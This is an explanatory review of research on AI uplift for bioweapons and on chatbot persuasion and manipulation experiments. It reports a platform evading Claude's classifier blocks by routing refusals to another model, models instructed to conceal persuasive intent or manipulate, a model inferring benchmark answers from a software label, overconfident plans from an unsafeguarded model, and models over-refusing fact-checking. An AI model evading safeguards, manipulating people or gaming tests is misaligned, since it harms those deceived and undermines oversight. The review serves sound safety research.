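Biology is the most discussed route to catastrophic misuse of AI, mainly because a pathogen that spreads between people makes its own copies. The harm from a release therefore doesn't depend on how much money or material the attacker has, whereas a government that wants to do more damage with nuclear weapons has to build and fire more of them. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a million new infections in the twentieth round. Real epidemics slow down sooner, as people become immune or stay at home, but the attacker doesn't have to do anything to keep them going. Another reason is that medicine uses much of the same knowledge and equipment, so thousands of ordinary laboratories have them.

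*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Seventy per cent believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures opinion; there is less evidence on how much AI changes a person's chance of success, and that evidence is more mixed.

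### The stages of an attack

In general terms, a biological attack has five stages:

- Intent: somebody has to want to cause mass death, and go on wanting it through months or years of work.
- Knowledge: they need a plan that could work.
- Materials: they have to get equipment and supplies without attracting attention.
- Laboratory work: they have to make the weapon, or find someone who can.
- Release: they have to expose enough people for the harm to take hold.

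Language models most obviously help with knowledge. They can summarise research, compare plans and suggest why an experiment failed, which also makes some of the laboratory work easier. They can advise on purchases and logistics, but they can't supply the materials, and the intent has to come from a person.

An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so it is easy to misjudge how much help with one stage raises the overall risk. Suppose a determined attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting the knowledge right, 50 per cent for materials, 5 per cent for laboratory work and 50 per cent for release, which gives a 0.25 per cent chance of complete success. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent, the overall chance quadruples to 1 per cent, even though laboratory work is still the bottleneck and perfect knowledge would raise the total only to 1.25 per cent.

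Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only the tools they already have. For example, a chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

Uplift for novices and uplift for experts are different problems. There are far more novices, but each starts with almost no chance of success. If AI raised a novice's chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, the uplift would be tenfold. If it raised an expert's chance from 5 to 10 per cent, the uplift would be only twofold, but about 5,600 novices would have to attempt an attack with this help to add as much risk as that one expert.

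Experts may also gain more from specialist AI models trained on biological data. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from GovAI, an AI governance research centre, argues that language-model agents could help more people remove the safeguards from these models and could speed up the creation of new models aimed at harmful capabilities. If so, the gap between novices and experts would narrow, because the agent would supply some of the skill needed to use the specialist models.

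### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test of how much AI helps novices with laboratory biology, a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless research virus.

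The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three of the project's core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The most notable difference was on a task where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without.

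After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

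The finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. With so few finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent reliably, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group.

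Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without models became more convinced that lacking them was a disadvantage.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one project. But unlike the participants, who had eight weeks, a real attacker could take years, study in the evenings and ask friends for help.

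### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Others thought the models of mid-2025 simply weren't good enough. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe it in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

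One task began with a choice of materials that a person could work out entirely at a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but many had requested several options, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12, or 41 per cent, completed the task. The original count implied about half that success rate, and so overstated how many people had the right plan but failed at the bench.

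The true success rate for hands-on work could be lower than 41 per cent, because people who picked the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If 41 per cent of all 60 people had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. Good advice would then have roughly doubled the number of successes without improving anyone's manual skill.

A better chatbot changes little if hands-on skill was the main obstacle, and the danger then grows only as fast as people can practise. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, each better model removes some of the barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that the older models handled poorly written questions much worse. They suggest that future trials could find greater uplift.

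That is a reasonable prediction, but nobody has tested it in a laboratory. A novice can misunderstand correct advice or follow it badly. A larger trial with 2026 models would resolve more of the uncertainty than any further study of the 2025 transcripts.

### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. These cases show people doing such work on their own initiative, whereas laboratory trials show what people can do when researchers ask them to. Anthropic believes that no company had published such evidence before.

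The first case began when a safety classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter a mosquito-borne virus in ways that affect how well it spreads and escapes immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer built a feature that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

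In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. A third user, the customer of a reseller, had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour on how certain viruses disable the immune response. The classifiers did not block this work, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

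The other two cases involved toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to catalogue and optimise venom toxins, with the explicit goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

These users' ultimate aims are unknown. Anthropic calls them working scientists and says it is not claiming that they intended harm. The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Some later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. For example, Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, presents the cases as people trying to use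 AI to do harm.

The secrecy is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it may seem, because a scientist in a country where Claude is blocked has to hide their location to use it for anything, including cancer research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The deliberately vague progress reports are harder to explain this way, although commercial or state secrecy might account for them.

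Outsiders can't check these accounts, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective. But the company also admits that its classifiers let through most of the work in three of the five cases, which makes its safeguards look less effective. It takes the cases as evidence of state-linked research by people who routinely evade its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats". These people were trained scientists with institutional support, so the Active Site trial, which tested novices, is a poor guide to how much AI helped them.

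### What developers say about their newest models

AI companies publish the results of their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

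Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them treats the model as past the lower threshold but short of the higher one. For Mythos 5, from the previous generation, Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

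The evidence on Mythos 5.1 comes largely from specialists who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with a version that had no safeguards. They scored its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert significant time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert gave it a 4. The experts found it strong on logistics and literature reviews, but it rarely produced new ideas and made errors that took expertise to notice. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these mistakes, while others built on them.

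A defensive exercise in the same system card provides evidence to the contrary. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Some of the biologists knew plant diseases and the others were generalists. Teams whose biologist knew plant diseases scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. With only five teams, the exercise can at best suggest that AI may help a capable scientist move into a neighbouring field more than it helps a beginner enter biology.

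OpenAI rates a model as "High" in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* gives GPT-5 that rating as a precaution, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does the same for all three models in that family. Neither company claims to have seen a novice succeed, but both treat their models as dangerous because they can no longer rule out that one could.

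OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports mixed results on biology tests. Experts drew on unpublished experience to write questions about why laboratory procedures had failed, and Astra scored 48 per cent on them. This was above the threshold of 36 per cent, which was set at the level of an expert who beats 80 per cent of their peers. But Astra scored below OpenAI's preliminary thresholds on all four current tests of more advanced biological design, and on some it did hardly better than its predecessor.

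SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra before its release, as it had tested an earlier OpenAI model for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed no comparable outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold, but criticises this omission. It also notes that the finding may rest on fewer than ten experts. With so few, a single expert who was more sceptical or more inventive could noticeably change the median.

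### Is hands-on skill the real barrier?

Jetelina argues in Portside that AI mainly helps people acquire knowledge faster, and that somebody still has to grow, modify and handle dangerous organisms. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives this some support. The cult wanted mass death, had plenty of money and trained scientists, and tried for years to make biological weapons, but its biological attacks apparently killed nobody. In 1995 its members used nerve gas on the Tokyo underground instead and killed more than a dozen people.

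Another difficulty, Jetelina points out, is that viruses tend to be highly lethal or highly contagious but seldom both, because a virus that quickly kills its host has less time to spread. She calls this trade-off very hard, but not impossible, to get around. Some diseases have killed a large share of the people they infected and still spread across continents.

The reanalysis is one reply, because part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was the result of poor advice. Another comes from the trial itself, where more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed, within eight weeks, a task that was supposed to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this result challenges that assumption. Tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but people may not be very good at guessing which tasks require it.

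The stronger reply is that some people, such as the scientists in Anthropic's cases, already have the laboratory skills. People like them may instead be limited by time, ideas or knowledge of a neighbouring field, and models seem to help with at least some of those. Experienced biologists are the most worrying group of users but also the least studied, because researchers have yet to publish a randomised trial of AI help for them in a laboratory.

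### How many people want mass death?

Very few people want to kill everyone, and most known biological attacks had limited aims. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants in 1984, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. About 750 people fell ill, and nobody died. States have more resources, but a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it.

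One attacker among many can be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and the wish to kill on a huge scale. Experts can be attackers too. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

The rarity of such people lowers the risk, probably by a lot. It also makes the remaining risk very hard to estimate, because a handful of cases over fifty years are little evidence of how many people would try if the work became much easier. Aum's failure may have put others off, and a well-publicised success could encourage more attempts.

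### Benchmarks and real-world risk

Most evidence about AI and biology comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing AI systems. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a preprint by Stephen Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews the field. It focuses on how far benchmark results are from being an estimate of real-world risk.

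An AI model's score on a biology test can greatly overstate how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. On a test of practical virology questions, Astra scored 58 per cent, while Anthropic gives the experts' average as 22 per cent. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. In Active Site's laboratory, the estimated advantage was only a factor of 1.4.

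Some benchmarks also become unreliable. OpenAI is retiring one in which the model had to find the only protein among five that binds to a target. The instructions did not specify how many of the five would bind, but some trial versions of the model inferred from a label in the software that only one did.

Benchmarks can also understate the danger. A low score may mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools, and an expert may get far more out of a system than testers do with standard questions. Nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, in which people try to build a real weapon. Benchmarks are therefore better for spotting a sudden change between models than for estimating the chance of an attack. Laboratory trials with harmless substitutes can provide some of the missing evidence.

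### DNA synthesis screening and other layers

Biologists usually order DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This practice, called synthesis screening, can catch someone who got past a chatbot's refusals with a false story, because they still have to buy the materials and the company inspects the order itself.

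Many companies screen DNA orders voluntarily, so an attacker can look for one that doesn't. AI may also help people disguise an order. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening software missed them. Developers updated the software, which then caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and did not make the toxins.

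Recent models do not reliably design orders that would pass screening and still be usable. In one test of this ability, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing grade means a design would work in reality. According to OpenAI, Astra gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on a similar task, but expert reviewers were unsure that the answer was practical. An AI system good enough to help with both the science and disguising the orders would weaken two layers of protection at once.

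In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against a large AI-enabled attack. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes them as ways to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse early and deter attackers. Good preparation for epidemics counts as deterrence, because a biological weapon is less attractive if doctors can quickly contain the outbreak. Steph Guerra, who led the work, told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

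Safeguards inside the models change faster than any other layer, but a refusal by one company's model achieves little if an equally capable model elsewhere answers the question. The platform in Anthropic's first case exploited this. Refusals also hinder defenders. When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he ended up checking them by hand. Screening at the point of sale seems a better trade-off, since it works whichever model the customer used and places little burden on honest researchers.

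### Dangerous help for well-meaning researchers

A catastrophe could also start with research meant to prevent one. To learn which viruses might cause the next pandemic, some researchers alter them and study the effects. Anthropic notes that the work on animal viruses in its second case could help people recognise a natural threat early, but could also guide an attacker or lead to a damaging laboratory accident. In 1979, for example, a leak from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The outbreak stayed local because the disease did not pass from person to person.

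AI could raise this risk by making the research easier. If twice as many laboratories run a dangerous kind of experiment with the same care, the expected number of accidents doubles. The new laboratories may well be less careful, since a model that helps them solve the scientific problems doesn't give them years of experience with containment.

Mythos 5.1 gave its expert testers optimistic plans and told them that practical obstacles were not a problem until they objected. The testers used a version without safeguards, which may have a stronger tendency to do this. Such overconfidence would probably ruin an attacker's plan, but it might lead a well-meaning researcher who already has a working laboratory to underestimate the danger.

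A model also cannot always detect what its help is for. Anthropic compares the problem to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI system that analyses one dataset or edits one grant application has even less information about the whole project than those researchers had.

Developers increasingly want to reserve their strongest biological capabilities for vetted users. That should reduce misuse, but vetted scientists at respectable institutions could still make this kind of mistake, and checking their identity doesn't make a risky experiment safer. A biosafety committee could do more by asking, before the work begins, what the finished organism would do if it escaped, and by getting the answer from someone other than the researcher or the AI model that helped plan the work.

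## How well AI persuades people in experiments

AI could also contribute to a catastrophic action by talking a person into it. No experiment has tested this, but researchers have measured how far chatbots can shift people's political opinions and, more recently, whether they can get people to sign petitions or give money. In typed conversations, the best chatbots now do better at these tasks than champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

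### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes minds with reasons that people can inspect, while manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In their account, a rational persuader is open about the goal and offers evidence that can survive scrutiny. A manipulator exploits biases or misrepresents information so that the other person reasons badly. They count manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because it attempts to undermine someone's ability to decide.

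Manipulation is hard to distinguish from other persuasion in practice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into donating to charity, which looks like manipulation because it bypasses their reasoning. But people also accept most of what others tell them without consciously weighing it, and an honest friend who says a road is closed is not manipulating them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adds that many conversations contain both kinds of influence. Most experiments therefore measure the total effect of a conversation without separating the two.

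Changing what people say they think may not change what they do. For example, someone can rate a charity very highly but not donate to it.

### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, adults recruited online read a political statement and rate their agreement with it from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a persuasive conversation or a control conversation, in which a chatbot discusses something unrelated to politics. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference between their final ratings comes from either the conversations or chance.

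Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The control group finishes at 41, because answers drift a little when people answer the same question twice. The persuaded group finishes at 53. The effect is the difference between the two, 12 percentage points. Persuasion could have moved everyone in the persuaded group by 12 points, or moved a fifth of them by 60 points and the rest not at all.

Some experiments measure the share of people who do something, such as support a policy or sign a petition. An effect of 12 percentage points then means 12 more people in every hundred, which can't be compared directly with 12 points on an agreement scale.

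### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison so far of AI and human persuaders. In four preregistered experiments, AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI. The AI systems were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from information.

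The human persuaders came from four groups: a representative sample of online workers, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament, competitive debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All groups except the first competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

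| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. They outperformed the debaters by more than the debaters outperformed ordinary online workers. The AI systems were more persuasive on all ten issues, though their advantage was smaller among people who knew more about the issue or already agreed with the statement.

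Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, in case the average hid a few exceptional individuals. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI systems. The best was a debater who shifted opinions by 9.9 points. This method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, which could hide a rare talent. Without that adjustment, only three results were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

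### Coached debaters and a slower AI

Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second attempt after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Compared only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

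In the first experiment, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much and how fast it can write, rather than from special insight into people. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People who talked to the limited AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but they found it more human.

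The experiment's rules probably made this advantage larger than it would be outside the experiment. People could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaigner could paste in prepared answers or ask a chatbot to write them.

### Campaign videos and elections

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with 30-to-60-second videos of a human advocate making the case. In August 2025 they asked 12,988 people about one of two policies. For one policy, making illegal immigrants eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, the video raised the share who supported it by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. The four models' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

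The chatbots argued against the other policy, a higher minimum wage. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated the video's effect from an earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The comparison can help a campaign choose between the two methods, but it doesn't show that a machine argues better than a person. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words, about four times as many as most people can say in a minute. It could also answer objections, which a video can't. The contest with the debaters is much better evidence on that question, because both sides held conversations.

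Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 people in the United States talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) estimate that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than 1 percentage point. The American effect was still fairly small, perhaps because most voters already had firm opinions about Trump.

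### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots can change what people do. They recruited 14,779 adults in Britain for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026. A chatbot tried to get each person to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

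Conversations with an AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to direct money to the organisation behind the petition. Their effect on people's willingness to do tedious work for the organisation was less certain. People clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money, but that result depended on the child poverty petition.

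The researchers instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and told participants about this afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if the persuader is open about its goal, so even the conversations that relied on facts did not meet their standard.

The second petition experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model choose among the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

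Across the versions of the chatbot that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, those that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting people to sign a petition. This is weak evidence that opinions and actions are unrelated, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, which had similar effects on signing, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect. A more informative analysis showed that the chatbots mostly changed the opinions of people who did not yet support the petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already did. An AI system may therefore affect behaviour most by prompting people to act on views they already hold.

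The fourth experiment in the comparison with human experts also measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

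That makes the AI a little more than three times as effective, though an earlier version of the paper gave the figure as "nearly 3x". The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain. The AI persuaded 6 more people in every 100 to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage in a typed chat, since they usually work face to face.

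### Information, tailoring, size and training

The best evidence on why chatbots change opinions comes from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. A conversation with a chatbot was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in the study than a 200-word message from the same model.

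In one experiment, researchers told AI models to use one of eight approaches, such as storytelling or appealing to the other person's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested.

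It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular reader. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases people are responding to the reasons themselves, but in the third a long list could persuade them even if the arguments were weak.

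Tailoring arguments to each person's age, politics and anxieties, which many people have worried AI will do, showed little or no clear benefit in two studies. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models this kind of information in three ways, and it added only 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Other researchers have found larger effects from matching messages to a reader's psychological profile, so the question remains unsettled. A chatbot can also adapt to what a person says in conversation, so having a profile may help it less.

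A model's size affects its persuasiveness more than tailoring does, but how it is trained can matter more than its size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with about 1.6 points of extra persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

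The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would be most convincing. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Anyone can download Llama, so the safeguards on commercial chatbots would not stop someone from doing this. The same technique added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

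Some of the evidence does not fit the explanation based on the quantity of information. When Chen and colleagues used exactly the same instruction to provide information, it made little difference to how persuasive Claude Sonnet 4 was and made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read single texts on ten political issues, and GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did. Extra training on persuasive writing made a small model's texts more effective. The quantity of information seems to explain much of how AI changes opinions in long conversations, but less of how short texts do. The petition results suggest that getting people to act also depends on something else.

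### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

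This doesn't mean that falsehoods are more convincing. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 study and the election study, gave much the same explanation in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. In the election study, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

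People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. This blurs the line between persuasion and manipulation. Someone who weighs 37 claims in good faith is responding to reasons, but some of those claims are false, and they can't check them properly in a quarter of an hour. A campaigner who asks only for a convincing and truthful case can therefore mislead people without intending to.

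Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulation more directly, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. In others it had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those techniques, and it was told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour on questions of public policy, finance and health. But how often it used these techniques did not reliably predict how far it changed people's minds. A developer who counts manipulative phrases in a model's output could therefore misjudge its influence.

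### How long the effects last

The effects fade, though not completely. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the election study, about a third remained after the same period, according to Vargiu and Nai.

The longest follow-up was in the comparison with human experts, where 2,782 people rated the same policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after the original conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also did not detect that people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children gave more of a new £1 bonus than the control group did.

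A lasting change of 1.9 points is still notable for one short conversation, and its persistence makes it less likely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It is unclear whether repeated conversations would persuade people further or whether people would grow tired of them. The fading matters less for actions than for opinions, because a person who signs a petition during the conversation has still signed it months later.

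### What the experiments leave untested

The participants in these studies were paid to take part and had agreed to talk to somebody. In the election study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, most people can end the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. The persuaders were also strangers who communicated only in writing. A doctor, a friend or a trusted adviser might do much better than a debater. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians.

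Three of the largest studies come from overlapping teams linked to AISI and use similar methods. The Yale experiment by Chen and colleagues, a separate group, also found large effects in another country, which makes it less likely that the findings depend on one set of researchers.

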